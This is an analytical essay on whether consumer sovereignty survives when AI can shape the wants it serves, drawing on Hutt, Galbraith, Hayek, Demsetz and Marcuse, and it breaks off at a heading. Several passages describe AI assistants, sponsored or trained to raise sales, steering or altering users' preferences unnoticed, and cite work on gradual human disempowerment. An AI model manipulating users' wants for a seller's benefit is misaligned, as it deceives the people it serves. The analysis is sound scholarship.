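# Consumer sovereignty when AI shapes the preferences it serves

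## What consumer sovereignty is and how AI could undermine it

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that consumers' wants guide what an economy produces, and that serving those wants is good for consumers. Economists have used it both to describe markets and to defend them. A bakery stays open only if it bakes bread that customers want to buy, and the customers are supposedly better off as a result. That defence is harder to make when the bakery has also influenced what its customers want. Sellers have always had some influence over wants, mostly through advertising. Artificial intelligence (AI) may give them much more, because a system that talks with each customer separately can tailor what it says to each one at little cost.

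William Harold Hutt, a London-born economist who spent most of his career in Cape Town, popularized the term "consumer sovereignty" in his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). He may not have invented it, according to *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2020). People have power over society through what they buy and decline to buy, which Hutt called the consumer's "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". In his definition, consumers are sovereign as long as they have not, as citizens, handed that power to political institutions to use with authority over them.

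Hutt had little to say about whether consumers choose well. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that he gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare or market efficiency, and argued mainly that consumer sovereignty keeps a society politically stable. Desmarais-Tremblay puts more weight on liberty. Neither argument requires people to form their tastes independently. Hutt wrote that other individuals and groups mould our tastes, sometimes deliberately, and he doubted that persuasive advertising did society much good. He also disliked a lot of what the public bought, but thought a liberal had to tolerate it.

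### Control and welfare

Later economists also used "consumer sovereignty" to mean that each consumer is the best judge of what is good for him or her. This is the welfare sense. In the control sense, which is close to Hutt's, it means that consumers' purchases determine what an economy produces. People often assert both claims together, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose pharmacies compete freely and manufacturers make whatever headache remedies sell. If buyers cannot tell a useful pill from a harmful tonic, control holds because their purchases still decide what the factories make, but welfare fails because they are poor judges of what is good for them. If a ministry instead fixes the list of remedies and ignores sales, a woman who has had migraines for twenty years may still know better than any official which pill helps her. In that case welfare holds, but control fails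 because her knowledge has no effect on what the factories make.

American law has long treated drugs as a case of the first kind. Rothenberg's encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* explains that the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and its amendments banned toxic ingredients and required honest labels because one mistake with a drug can do irreversible damage, so buyers cannot safely learn by trial and error. Demand still determined which permitted remedies were made.

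An early answer to worries about advertising holds for only one of these two senses. Frederic Benham, who wrote a popular British textbook, conceded in 1938 that even slaves may advise and cajole a monarch, but replied that "he remains a monarch none the less". This is a fair point about control, since a king whose courtiers talk him into a ruinous war still gave the order, but it doesn't follow that the war was good for him.

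### What the first welfare theorem takes as given

The best-known formal argument that markets serve people well comes from welfare economics, the study of when one state of an economy is better than another. A preference here is a ranking, so a person prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea higher. Economists cannot observe the ranking, so they usually infer it from behaviour. If she buys tea when coffee costs the same, they say she has a revealed preference for tea. An economy is Pareto efficient when no change could make anyone better off, by their own preferences, without making someone else worse off. This is a modest standard, since an economy in which one person owns nearly everything can meet it.

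The first welfare theorem connects the standard to markets. Perrier (2026) gives the usual statement in *Post-AGI Economies*, a paper on economies with artificial general intelligence: every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets are complete and people are "locally nonsatiated", meaning that they would always prefer some slightly different basket of goods. Buyers and sellers must also take prices as given, and nobody's actions may affect others except through prices.

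The proof is simplest when people trade goods they already own, and each can spend what those goods are worth. Suppose somebody proposes to redistribute the same goods so that Ann gains and nobody loses. At market prices, Ann's new basket must cost more than she can spend, because otherwise she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they can spend. If it cost less, they could have bought it and used the change to get something they liked even better. In symbols, with *p* for prices, *y* for a person's proposed basket and *e* for the goods that person started with, *p·y* > *p·e* for Ann and *p·y* ≥ *p·e* for everyone else. Together, the proposed baskets would then cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth. But the baskets contain only those goods, so no such redistribution exists.

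The proof uses Ann's ranking both to explain what she bought and to determine whether the redistribution would leave her better off. The ranking must be the same in both uses, and the proof takes it as given, with no account of where it came from. Perrier lists among the theorem's background assumptions that preferences are exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the economy under study.

Suppose Ann owns a pound of coffee but prefers tea, while Ben owns a pound of tea but prefers coffee. This allocation is inefficient, and a swap would fix it. If a stranger instead persuades Ann to prefer coffee and Ben to prefer tea, the original allocation becomes Pareto efficient without a swap. Judged by the preferences they end up with, persuasion worked as well as trade. Rothenberg recognized that if wants are easy enough to manipulate, it might be more efficient to make whatever is cheap and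 then persuade people that it is exactly what they want. For this reason, he thought the principle of consumer sovereignty would have little force if consumers were very suggestible.

On one view, the theorem still holds, but only relative to whatever preferences people now have. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, model people with endogenous preferences, meaning preferences that are partly a product of the economic arrangements they are used to judge. They conclude that such preferences are less of a problem for the welfare theorems than some pioneers of the subject believed, but make market failures more disturbing. On another view, the theorem no longer applies, because its conditions exclude unpriced effects of one party on another. A companion paper to Perrier's, *Post-AGI Economies: Superposition and the Second Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*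 (2026), defines one such effect that textbooks leave out, a "manipulation externality", as an action by one agent that alters how another agent's preferences form, with no price attached. On either view, the theorem does not prove that buyers benefit when sellers satisfy wants the sellers created.

### Two ways to lose the connection

The theorem describes an ideal market. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what keeps the actual economy serving people and whether AI could stop it from doing so. The paper argues more broadly that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

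Kulveit and colleagues begin their discussion of the economy with two figures. US consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. The first measures spending and the second income, so they shouldn't be added, but together they show an economy made up mostly of people producing things for other people. For example, people in rich countries can count on being able to buy coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay them mainly because they also do paid work. Consumers sometimes steer this system on purpose, such as through boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think the ordinary purchases people make without meaning to steer anything matter more.

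Consumers could lose their influence over production if they no longer have money to spend. If AI does the work, households will no longer get most of their income from wages, and unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, production will shift towards whoever does have money. It is unclear how likely this is. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. The result assumes competitive markets and, according to the paper, may not hold where the share falls because firms extract rents. Higher pay would also address only part of the worry, because workers whose pay rises while their share falls can buy more than before but command a smaller portion of what the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues call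 this relative disempowerment. In their own simplified model, wages rise for a while before they collapse.

The connection can also fail while people keep their incomes and go on spending, if the firms they buy from have formed their wants. The 70% figure would not show this, because it measures household spending and not how people came to want what they bought.

Kulveit and colleagues describe most of this second story, though outside their chapter on the economy. They note that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, that companies shape culture through advertising, and that AI could get better at exploiting psychological weaknesses. But they define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, so an economy that first produced the wants and then satisfied them would count as fully aligned. They say one can still study how different cultural patterns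 affect human welfare, but this requires a measure of welfare other than satisfied wants, and finding one is a large part of the difficulty.

This report is about the second failure. It also differs from handing the shopping itself to an AI system, which *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) calls a "proxy consumer", though the two could easily occur together.

### The argument in four premises

Stated as numbered premises, with the last drawn from the other three, the worry is this:

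1. Markets serve the wants people act on.
2. Serving those wants benefits people only if the wants have some standing independent of the seller.
3. AI lets sellers form wants cheaply and individually.
4. So market success stops being evidence of benefit.

Ruan (2026) makes a closely related argument in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. AI systems can persuade people, rearrange their options and respond to their choices, so they can become very effective at satisfying wants they helped create. Ruan concludes that revealed preferences are "not always exogenous evidence of welfare", which is a more cautious claim than premise 4.

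Premise 1 is mostly harmless as a description, but the words "act on" matter. Someone may want to spend less time on a phone and still pick it up forty times a day, and a market will serve that behavior rather than the wish to change it. The question about habit, addiction and engagement is whether products can be built to make people act against what they want. Shopping agents raise a different problem for the premise, since a purchase made by software may not express its owner's wants.

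Most of the philosophical difficulty is in premise 2. Perrier asserts, more than argues, that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent in welfare to satisfying a self-formed one. But hardly any preference is strictly self-formed, as Hutt already saw, so "some standing independent of the seller" cannot mean "untouched by other people", since hardly any purchase would then benefit the buyer. Ruan suggests that the person should be informed, endorse the want on reflection and remain able to revise it. The question is whether such a test can establish when a want counts as the consumer's own. That question is related to the older dispute between John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek over whether producers create the wants they satisfy, and to the claim of some social critics that whole societies can have false needs.

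Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the evidence so far does not establish it. Kulveit and colleagues offer it as a forecast. It could be tested by research on how advertising works, experiments on how far chatbots can steer what people buy, and studies of whether a system trained only to hold attention changes its users' tastes without anyone intending it. The words "cheaply" and "individually" both need support. A television campaign is expensive, and everyone sees the same one, so rivals and journalists can respond to it, whereas they cannot respond to a private conversation they do not see.

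The step to premise 4 is better understood as a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new products benefit their buyers, and that nine in ten of the beneficial products sell well, compared with one in ten of the useless ones. A product that sells well then has a 90% chance of being beneficial. If sellers shape their customers' wants so that six in ten of the useless products also sell well, that chance falls to 60%, not much better than the 50% one would guess without sales data. Sales stop being evidence of benefit altogether only when useless products sell as well as beneficial ones. Even then, strong sales would not be evidence of harm, because shaping a want can also help the buyer. A bookseller who talks a customer into a lifelong taste for Russian novels has probably done him a favour. The record of tobacco, processed food and gambling can help show how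 much this kind of influence weakens sales as evidence in real markets. Whether any other measure of benefit can replace sales depends on whether welfare can be judged when tastes change.

Hutt's defence of markets would survive much of this, because it does not depend on premise 2. If the point of consumer sovereignty is liberty or social peace, it matters less where people's wants come from. Robert Sugden's more recent proposal, to judge an economy by what people are free to obtain, has a similar advantage. But Hutt thought people would accept the discipline of the market partly because its forces are impersonal and impartial. That description does not obviously fit a seller whose software has studied a particular customer and is trying to shape what she wants.

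## Do producers create the wants they satisfy?

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that producers in rich countries increasingly create the wants they satisfy. In *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1958), he attacked the habit of treating more production as a country's main goal. He thought the United States had expensive televisions and clean houses but poor schools and filthy streets, and that economists kept finding reasons for it to make more of what it already had. In his view, those reasons failed because the process that satisfies wants also creates them, which he called the dependence effect.

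### Galbraith's argument

Galbraith started from diminishing marginal utility: each extra unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. A second loaf matters less to a hungry family than the first. One might expect a person's later purchases to matter less than earlier ones even when the goods differ, since people presumably buy the important things first. He complained that economists avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. A man who was once glad of a roof that didn't leak now wants a new car. He has changed, so nobody can prove that the car matters less to him than the roof did.

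Galbraith admitted that he couldn't prove it either, and asked where the want for the car came from. People usually defend more production on the ground that it satisfies urgent wants. Galbraith argued that wants are urgent only if they are "original with" the person who has them, and above all only if making the goods did not also create the wants. In a rich society, he said, production does create wants, and creates more of them as output grows, so those wants cannot justify the production.

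Galbraith illustrated this with demons. Suppose demons attack a man every morning and fill him with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. However silly the cravings, anyone who finds him these goods does him a service. Now suppose that he raised the demons himself, and that every attempt to satisfy his cravings stirs the demons up further. He might then wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith accepted that an economy might serve wants with frivolous or even immoral origins, and objected only when serving the wants also produced them.

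Galbraith thought this could happen in two ways. One is emulation, in which a household buys a car and the neighbours then want one too. He drew on the economist James Duesenberry, who had argued that a society that prizes a rising standard of living gives people a drive to buy better goods, separate from the needs those goods are supposed to meet. The other is advertising, whose central function, according to Galbraith, is to create desires that did not exist before. His evidence was mostly how much firms spent on it. They launched new products with campaigns and raised their advertising budgets along with their output, and a later edition of the book puts total American advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion. This is weak evidence that advertising creates wants, because firms might spend just as much if it only told people what was for sale or took customers from a rival.

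Galbraith also argued that if advertising can affect a want, the want cannot be very urgent. A hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him he wants food. But Galbraith confuses how strongly people feel a want with how much they would gain from satisfying it. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a doctor may have to talk a patient into taking tablets he badly needs.

Suppose the dependence effect is real. Galbraith drew two conclusions from it in the same chapter, one much bolder than the other. The bolder is that much of what a rich country produces would have no utility without the effort that goes into selling it. In one sense this is almost a truism, because a gadget that nobody would want without an advertising campaign would be worth nothing to anybody without it. But that doesn't tell us what the gadget is worth to a woman who has seen the campaign and now wants one.

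The cautious conclusion is that we can't assume higher production makes people better off, because it also brings more wants. Suppose a family wants 100 things and has 80 of them. Output grows, and the family gets ten more things but also learns to want ten more, so it still lacks 20. The family has gained nothing if welfare depends on this shortfall, but it is better off if welfare depends on what it has and enjoys. Galbraith's dependence effect doesn't settle which measure to use. That choice is part of the wider problem of judging welfare when tastes change.

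### Hayek's reply

The best-known answer came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted the first part of the argument as "perfectly true". He thought our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to desire everything else because we see other people enjoying it. But he argued that learned wants can still be important, because otherwise the whole of human culture would be unimportant too.

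Hayek's main example was literature. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written them. His own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow was not, in Galbraith's phrase, original with himself. Schools try to give children a taste for literature and employ writers to help. If wants that producers create have no urgency, then a pupil's love of poetry doesn't matter when it comes only from her teacher, a conclusion Hayek thought absurd.

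Part of the reply rebuts a claim Galbraith never made, that wants have to be innate. He was willing to satisfy a sudden passion for chamber pots sent by demons, which is not innate in any ordinary sense. But the literature example also counts against what he did say. Writers produce both books and the appetite for them, so a want can come from production and still be well worth satisfying. The example does not show that a want is worth satisfying just because somebody has it. People who recommend Trollope tend to mention his humour or his understanding of character, and they would say the same to someone with no wish to read him. Galbraith's cautious conclusion therefore still holds, that a want created by production is poor evidence on its own that the production was worthwhile.

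Hayek had a separate answer on emulation. Galbraith had quoted John Maynard Keynes, who divided needs into those we feel whatever other people have, and those we feel only because satisfying them makes us superior to other people. Hayek replied that these are extreme cases, and that most goods in civilized life fit neither. He also recalled a type of European who went short of food to dress respectably. Such people may have been misguided, but nobody would conclude that they had more income than they could use wisely. The example doesn't defend bad spending, but it is a good objection to Galbraith's claim that a rich society no longer needs more goods, because people who spend badly can still have important unmet needs.

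The rest of Hayek's reply is about power, and it matters more for AI. He accused Galbraith of using slippery language, because calling wants "dependent on" production, or the "fruits of" it, suggests that producers determine what people want without quite saying so. Every producer tries to influence consumers, he argued, but how far any of them succeeds depends on what all the others do and on many influences unrelated to selling. Their uncoordinated efforts together form one part of the environment in which people acquire their tastes, and consumers can still choose among all the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. But he added that Galbraith had nowhere made this credible, and could hardly do so, because it isn't true.

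Hayek thought that even a consumer who heard from only one producer would be fairly safe, because "the much more powerful example of his fellows" would soon offset any harm. This is the weakest part of his case, because he observes in the same passage that once producers have swayed some consumers, those consumers become the example that influences the rest. Neighbours can therefore spread a seller's influence as well as correct it. Which they do probably depends on what they pass on. Seeing a neighbour's new car in the drive can make others want one, unless he also tells them that it keeps breaking down.

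### How large firms manage demand

Hayek had said that deliberate control by producers was "nowhere made credible". Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, offered a much fuller account of how it might work. Modern products need large amounts of capital and specialized labour years before anyone buys them. Ford took about three and a half years from deciding to make the Mustang to producing the first car. A firm that plans this far ahead wants to control its prices. But that is of little use if the public can refuse to buy at those prices, so the firm also has to manage how much people buy. Galbraith called the managers and specialists who run such firms the "technostructure". He thought they cared more about security and growth than about earning the highest possible profit.

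In what Galbraith called the accepted sequence, instructions run from the consumer to the market and then to the producer. In the revised sequence, the firm decides what it would like to make and then gets people to want it. It uses advertising, along with design, packaging and model changes that give the sales staff something to talk about. A firm tries to build a loyal customer base, and if sales slip, it changes the advertising or the product until something works. Rivals who are losing ground then do the same. Over time, he believed, each large firm ends up with a fairly reliable share of the market.

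Many economists thought that advertising by rival detergent makers was simply waste, since their campaigns cancel each other out. Galbraith answered that if advertising can move customers from one detergent to another, it can also move their spending from other things to detergent. He argued that even a company that made every car in the country would need to advertise, because people might otherwise travel some other way or spend the money on something else. He also argued that all the campaigns together expose people all day to the message that goods are important, which keeps them working and spending when they might have been content with what they had.

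The best answer to Hayek's point about uncoordinated producers is that their efforts can add up without coordination. Sellers offset each other when they want different things, as when each wants a customer to choose its own brand. When they all want the same thing, such as for her to buy more, they reinforce each other. No single producer has determined her wants, but none has any reason to encourage her to buy less.

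The dependence effect mainly threatens the welfare sense of consumer sovereignty, because wants can go on guiding production even if satisfying them does people little good. The revised sequence, from the 1967 book, threatens the control sense as well. Galbraith observed that a man who would get more satisfaction from spending on his house than on his car can correct the imbalance by spending more on the house, but General Motors can correct it equally well by changing its sales strategy. The stranger who persuades Ann and Ben to like the drinks they already own does the same thing. Chirat (2020), in *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, finds that readers have often misunderstood Galbraith's conception of preferences, and that his theory contradicts the logic of welfare economics. The General Motors example is a clear case of this contradiction, because welfare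 economics judges the market by the preferences that the company has just changed.

Galbraith did not think that firms had complete control over demand. The two sequences exist side by side, he wrote, "in the manner of a reversible chemical reaction", and consumers can still reject what they are offered. His critics often cited the Edsel, a car that Ford promoted heavily and the public declined to buy. He replied that firms don't manage demand perfectly, and that the Edsel was famous because such failures were so rare. The Edsel refutes the idea that firms determine wants, but we can't infer from one failure how often firms succeed in influencing them.

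### Looking for the evidence

The economist Harold Demsetz tested whether large firms had the power that Galbraith described. He reasoned that if advertising, size and market concentration let firms manage demand, the industries with the most of these should be the most stable. Demsetz (1974), in *Searching for the New Industrial State*, compared 375 industries from 1958 to 1970, using fluctuations in employment as his main measure of stability. Industries that advertised heavily were no more stable than others, and industries that a few firms dominated were less stable.

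Demsetz also looked at 70 firms for signs that managers were giving up profit for growth, by subtracting each firm's rate of return from its rate of sales growth. Across his experiments, 24 results could have favoured Galbraith, and none did. In an earlier test, Demsetz found that shares in thirteen leading defence contractors were about 21% riskier for investors than random portfolios of the same size, although Galbraith had described weapons contracts as nearly riskless.

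These results are strong evidence against the idea that advertising makes large firms secure, but much weaker evidence about whether it forms wants. Employment can fall because a factory buys new machines, even while its sales hold up. An industry might even be unstable because each firm's campaigns temporarily win customers from the others. Demsetz measured whether firms achieved the stability they sought, and advertising could change customers' tastes a good deal without producing that stability.

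Milton Friedman, a Chicago economist and advocate of free markets, used Demsetz's findings in a 1976 lecture, published as *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease* (1977). He also reported two conclusions from the research on advertising that Galbraith's work had provoked. One was that a very large part of advertising informs people rather than trying to persuade them. The other was that even a firm willing to persuade does better to find out what the public wants, make it and tell people about it than to try to change their tastes. In an extract printed with the lecture, the Shell executive Frank McFadzean wrote that none of the company's forecasts had turned out right over the years, and that the biggest errors were usually in prices. Such errors are hard to reconcile with the idea that the firm controls its markets.

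Friedman's point about finding out what people want is a claim about cost. If a company makes sour yogurt and most people like it sweet, it can change the recipe or try to change people's tastes, and changing the recipe is usually cheaper. AI might lower both costs. A system that talks with each customer can try to change her tastes, but it can also learn them, so cheaper persuasion doesn't necessarily mean that sellers will shape wants more. They are most likely to do so when the product is hard to change, as when a company already has a warehouse full of sour yogurt.

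Some economists kept the idea that an economy forms people's wants but put less weight on advertisers. Hodgson (2003), in *The Hidden Persuaders*, borrows the title of Vance Packard's popular book on advertising and manipulation, sets out objections to the claim that Packard and Galbraith shared, and asks how institutions shape individuals. In the early 1970s, Herbert Gintis had studied how economic institutions affect preferences, including in a 1972 article on consumer behaviour and sovereignty that Persky cites. In a town with no buses and no parks, for example, residents will probably come to want cars and large gardens, although no car maker or builder set out to produce those wants. Hayek's concession wouldn't cover this case, because nobody deliberately determined what the residents want. But a planner who cited their love of cars as proof that the town was well designed would still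 be arguing in a circle. Herbert Marcuse and other social critics who wrote about false needs made a more sweeping charge against whole societies.

### Four tests

Hayek's concession is probably more useful than he intended, because it suggests four questions to ask about any new way of selling: whether the influence is deliberate, whether it is aimed at particular people, whether it works when rival sellers are trying to influence the same people, and whether it holds up against the example of friends and neighbours. The answers are matters of degree, since no seller completely "determines" anybody's wants.

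| | A television campaign in 1958 | A literature teacher | A personal AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its provider sets it up to promote something |
| Aimed at particular people? | No | Yes, within a class | Yes |
| Effective against rivals? | Partly, since rivals can buy the next slot | Yes in lessons, less so outside them | Potentially, if the user consults only one |
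| Effective against peers? | Only if the peers are persuaded too | Often not | More so for purchases that peers don't see |

Galbraith and Hayek largely agreed that a television campaign isn't aimed at particular people. Galbraith thought television was ideal for managing demand because it held people's attention without effort and they didn't need to be able to read. But he said this management worked "not on the individual but on the mass", and that anyone determined enough could ignore it. A cereal company might raise its national sales by a few per cent without knowing which customers it had persuaded. Such a company is far from determining the wants of particular consumers, which Hayek denied that particular producers could do.

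The teacher is in a much stronger position. She knows which pupil might enjoy Trollope and which should start with detective stories, and if a book fails she can try another. Hardly anyone objects to this. The tests therefore measure how much power one person has over another's wants, and such power can be used well. It presumably helps that the teacher earns nothing when her pupils buy novels, and that if she teaches well they can explain why they dislike the ones she chose, though it remains an open question whether such conditions make a want the pupil's own.

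A personal AI assistant, a chatbot that someone regularly consults about meals, money or travel, could have at least as much information about its user as the teacher has about her pupils. It could also reach as many people as television, and its provider could earn money from what they buy. Chirat (2024) argues in *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society* that online behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements using records of what each person does online, already strengthens both the dependence effect and the revised sequence. An assistant can go further by asking what is putting a customer off and then answering the objection. This does not establish how much people's wants actually change, which has to be tested through experiments on chatbots and purchases.

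It is harder to judge whether a company is shaping tastes deliberately when it offers an AI assistant than when it runs a television campaign. A company might train a system to increase sales, and the system might change users' tastes in ways that nobody at the company chose or noticed. Hayek's concession, read literally, would not apply because nobody deliberately determined those tastes, but it is hard to see why the lack of intent should reassure users.

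The example of peers probably protects people better for some goods than for others. If an assistant talks a man into an ugly coat, his friends will see it. They are unlikely to see his insurance policy or his vitamin supplements, so he may never hear that they chose differently. He may also rely on the assistant to tell him what other people do. If it says that most men his age take a certain supplement, he is learning about his peers from a party with an interest in the sale.

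### Competition between assistants

Rival assistants could restore much of Hayek's answer. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about running shoes, and a shoe company has paid the provider to favour its brand. If she also asks an assistant with a different sponsor, neither sponsor decides what she buys. She can paste the first recommendation into the second assistant and ask what is wrong with it. This gives her an advantage over a television viewer in 1958, because a rival's commercial could not respond to the particular argument that had just persuaded the viewer.

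But she does have to ask, and much of the appeal of an assistant is that it saves her from shopping around. The second assistant also needs to know enough about her to advise her well. If the first provider makes her history hard to move, its rivals will know less about her feet, budget and old injuries, and she may reasonably trust them less. Competition will also do little about steering she cannot detect. She would notice if a shoe fell apart in a month, but probably not if it was slightly worse than one she never tried.

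Even when all of this goes well, competition mostly protects her choice of brand. If both providers earn a commission on any shoes she buys, neither gains by mentioning that her old pair will last until spring. Galbraith's detergent makers likewise competed over which detergent people bought, while all wanting them to buy detergent. A provider that charged a subscription and took no commission would lose no revenue by telling her to keep the old shoes, and could win customers by advertising that it gives such advice. Hayek's answer would then extend to whether she buys anything at all, provided she can tell which assistants earn money from her purchases.

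## False needs and the culture industry

Galbraith thought that satisfying wants created by production might do people little good. The Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists influenced by Karl Marx, made the more serious charge that such wants keep people loyal to a society that harms them.

The charge offered an answer to an old puzzle on the left, which is why the oppressed put up with oppressors they usually outnumber. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, quotes the writer Benbow, who asked in 1832 whether any power could have brought the people so low "if the people had understood their true interests". The usual answer to the puzzle is false consciousness, which McCoy defines as a failure to recognize and act on one's own interests. Benbow blamed superstition and prejudice. The Frankfurt School thought that films, cars and radio programmes could also keep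 people from understanding their interests, and that people would enjoy them.

### Standardized goods and trained audiences

Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer (1944) argued in *The Culture Industry* that film studios, radio networks and magazines turned out culture much as factories turned out cars. They wrote the chapter during the Second World War and published it in print in 1947 in their book *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Their drafts used the term "mass culture". According to Mao (2026), in *論演算法時代的文化工業* (roughly, "On the Culture Industry in the Algorithmic Age"), they changed it to "culture industry" because they did not believe that the masses had made this culture.

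Adorno and Horkheimer complained that the culture industry's products were all alike. Anyone who had seen enough films could tell from the opening who would be rewarded and who punished, and studios distrusted any script that was not based on a bestseller. Audiences normally have to fit a story's events together themselves, but a formula does this for them. The industry did offer variety, but Adorno and Horkheimer thought it had planned that too. Market researchers divided the public by income into red, green and blue areas on their charts, and the industry made products for each group. Adorno and Horkheimer thought the resulting differences were largely illusory, like those between Chrysler and General Motors cars.

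Horkheimer and Adorno used the term "pseudo-individuality" for a small detail that distinguishes a standard product. Their examples include a film star whose hair curls over one eye and a jazz solo that only seems improvised. They compared such details to the differences between Yale locks, which are fractions of a millimetre. The comparison is odd, because those small differences determine which key opens a lock. More recently, *Teas, symphonies and the culture industry*, a study of the television series *Bridgerton*, argues that the show's orchestral arrangements of current pop songs give repetition an illusion of refinement.

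Studios defended themselves by citing ticket sales. Adorno and Horkheimer accepted that the public liked the films, but said this was part of the system and did not excuse it. "The industry submits to the vote which it has itself inspired," they wrote. A man comes home tired from a factory and wants entertainment that takes no effort. He learns what to expect from the films he sees, then pays for more of the same, which the studio counts as demand.

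### Marcuse's true and false needs

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the group, turned this into a theory of needs. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) called needs false when particular social interests impose them on a person in order to repress him, and when they perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He thought most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume what advertisements recommend were false. He held that only the vital needs, for food, clothing and housing at the level a society can provide, had an unqualified claim to be satisfied.

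Under Marcuse's definition, whether a need is false depends on both where it comes from and what it does. Hunger keeps people in jobs they hate, but Marcuse didn't think the need for food was false. A taste for Trollope may come entirely from a teacher, but it doesn't seem to repress anyone.

Suppose a man loves his new car and works every Saturday to pay for it. Galbraith would doubt that the car does him much good. Marcuse could grant that it delights him, but would object that the delight gives him a reason to accept working Saturdays and to stop asking why such a productive country needs him to. Galbraith had noticed that advertising keeps people working. Marcuse held that this kind of effect makes a need false, however much pleasure comes with it, and he called the result "euphoria in unhappiness".

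The charge therefore applies to defences of the market that Galbraith's criticism did not challenge. Hutt had defended consumer sovereignty on grounds of liberty and social peace, but Marcuse thought the social peace was the problem. He also argued that liberty depends more on what people can choose than on how many options they have, and that "Free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves."

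But the man may work Saturdays for a simpler reason, which is that his employer offers six days a week or nothing and he has rent to pay. If so, he would keep working them even if he stopped caring about cars. Marcuse has to show that wants like his help keep people working, and he mostly asserts it.

### Who can call a need false?

One objection is that nobody has the standing to tell other people that their needs are false. Marcuse largely agreed. He wrote that individuals must decide "in the last analysis" which of their needs are false, but only once they are free to give their own answer, and that until then no tribunal may decide for them. If nobody may yet judge, however, he was not entitled to say that most needs for fun are false.

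One reply is that people often make mistakes about their interests. Leiter (2025), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, points out that almost every philosophical account of interests allows for this, except the view, popular with some economists, that a person's interests are his revealed preferences. Leiter also separates mistakes about ends from mistakes about means, and argues that Marx cared mostly about mistakes about means. In Marx's account of the French Revolution, the peasants and urban workers knew that they were badly off, but they were wrong to think that the political liberties the middle class wanted would fix it.

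Showing that someone has chosen the wrong means to an end takes evidence, but no special insight into how other people should live. If the man with the car works Saturdays to give his children a happy home, someone can reasonably tell him that his children would rather see him. But this argument supports only part of Marcuse's theory, because people usually want fun for its own sake.

The philosopher Raymond Geuss offered a better reply in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), a study of the Frankfurt School. In a passage that Leiter quotes, Geuss describes outlooks that people hold for motives they could not acknowledge. If they recognized those motives, they would see no reason to keep the outlook. Geuss was writing about systems of beliefs and attitudes, but the same test can apply to a single want, which is open to criticism if the person who has it would reject it on learning how it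 was formed.

A woman who buys an expensive mouthwash every week because she worries about her breath would probably stop if she learned that the manufacturer set out to create this worry and that nobody had ever noticed anything wrong. If she learned that she loves novels only because a teacher pressed them on her, she would probably be grateful to the teacher. Testing whether she would still endorse a preference after learning its origin separates Hayek's literature example from the cases that bothered Galbraith, which neither of them managed to do. She also makes the judgment herself, since the critic only supplies the information.

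She does have to be in a fit state to judge. *On Needs and Interests* (2006), a set of notes on Geuss's book, lists the conditions as freedom from deprivation, freedom from coercion and minimally correct information. These conditions require much less than the liberated society Marcuse was waiting for.

Some critics doubt that the way people acquire an outlook can make it false. A reviewer of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in The New York Review of Books found the idea far from clear. A man might take up running because an advertisement made him ashamed of his stomach, and be much better off for it. Geuss's test can handle this case, because the test is whether the runner would give up running once he knew how he came to want it, and he might well not. It has more trouble with the consumers described in the last sentence of Adorno and Horkheimer's chapter, who feel compelled to buy the industry's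 products even though they see through them. These consumers already know how their wants arose. They may have thought about the want and decided to keep it, or they may reject it but be unable to stop buying. Telling these two cases apart requires asking about their second-order preferences, meaning which wants they would like to have.

### What audiences do with what they get

Another objection is that the theory overstates how passive audiences are. A viewer can watch a romance for the costumes, laugh at its hero, or even find in it the courage to leave her husband. Mao describes a long dispute in which critics accused Adorno and Horkheimer of elitism and of ignoring the pleasure and initiative of audiences. *Adorno and the political economy of communication* links the turn away from Adorno to the rise of postmodern and cultural studies.

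Adorno and Horkheimer describe a housewife who goes to the cinema because she can sit in the dark for a few hours with nobody watching her. Whatever the studio meant the film to do to her, she uses the cinema as a place to rest. Her case supports their critics and defeats their own claim that one can infer a film's social effect from the film itself, since finding out what a film does to people requires studying the people.

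*Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* reports that working on a radio research project in America made Adorno suspicious of listeners' "spontaneous" reactions, which he thought earlier conditioning had shaped. Marcuse likewise said that the conditioning begins long before anyone turns on a television. Both may be right, but their answer is too easy, because if every reaction counts as conditioned, there is no point in asking listeners anything.

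A better reply is that interpreting a film gives people no say over which films get made. Someone who watches a soap opera as a joke still counts as a viewer. The sponsor pays the same for her, and she goes back to work on Monday as before. Reinterpretation is good evidence that people get more out of mass culture than Adorno and Horkheimer thought, so it supports consumer sovereignty in the welfare sense. It counts against Marcuse's view only when it changes what people are willing to put up with, as it does for the woman who leaves her husband.

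### Whether anything could count against the theory

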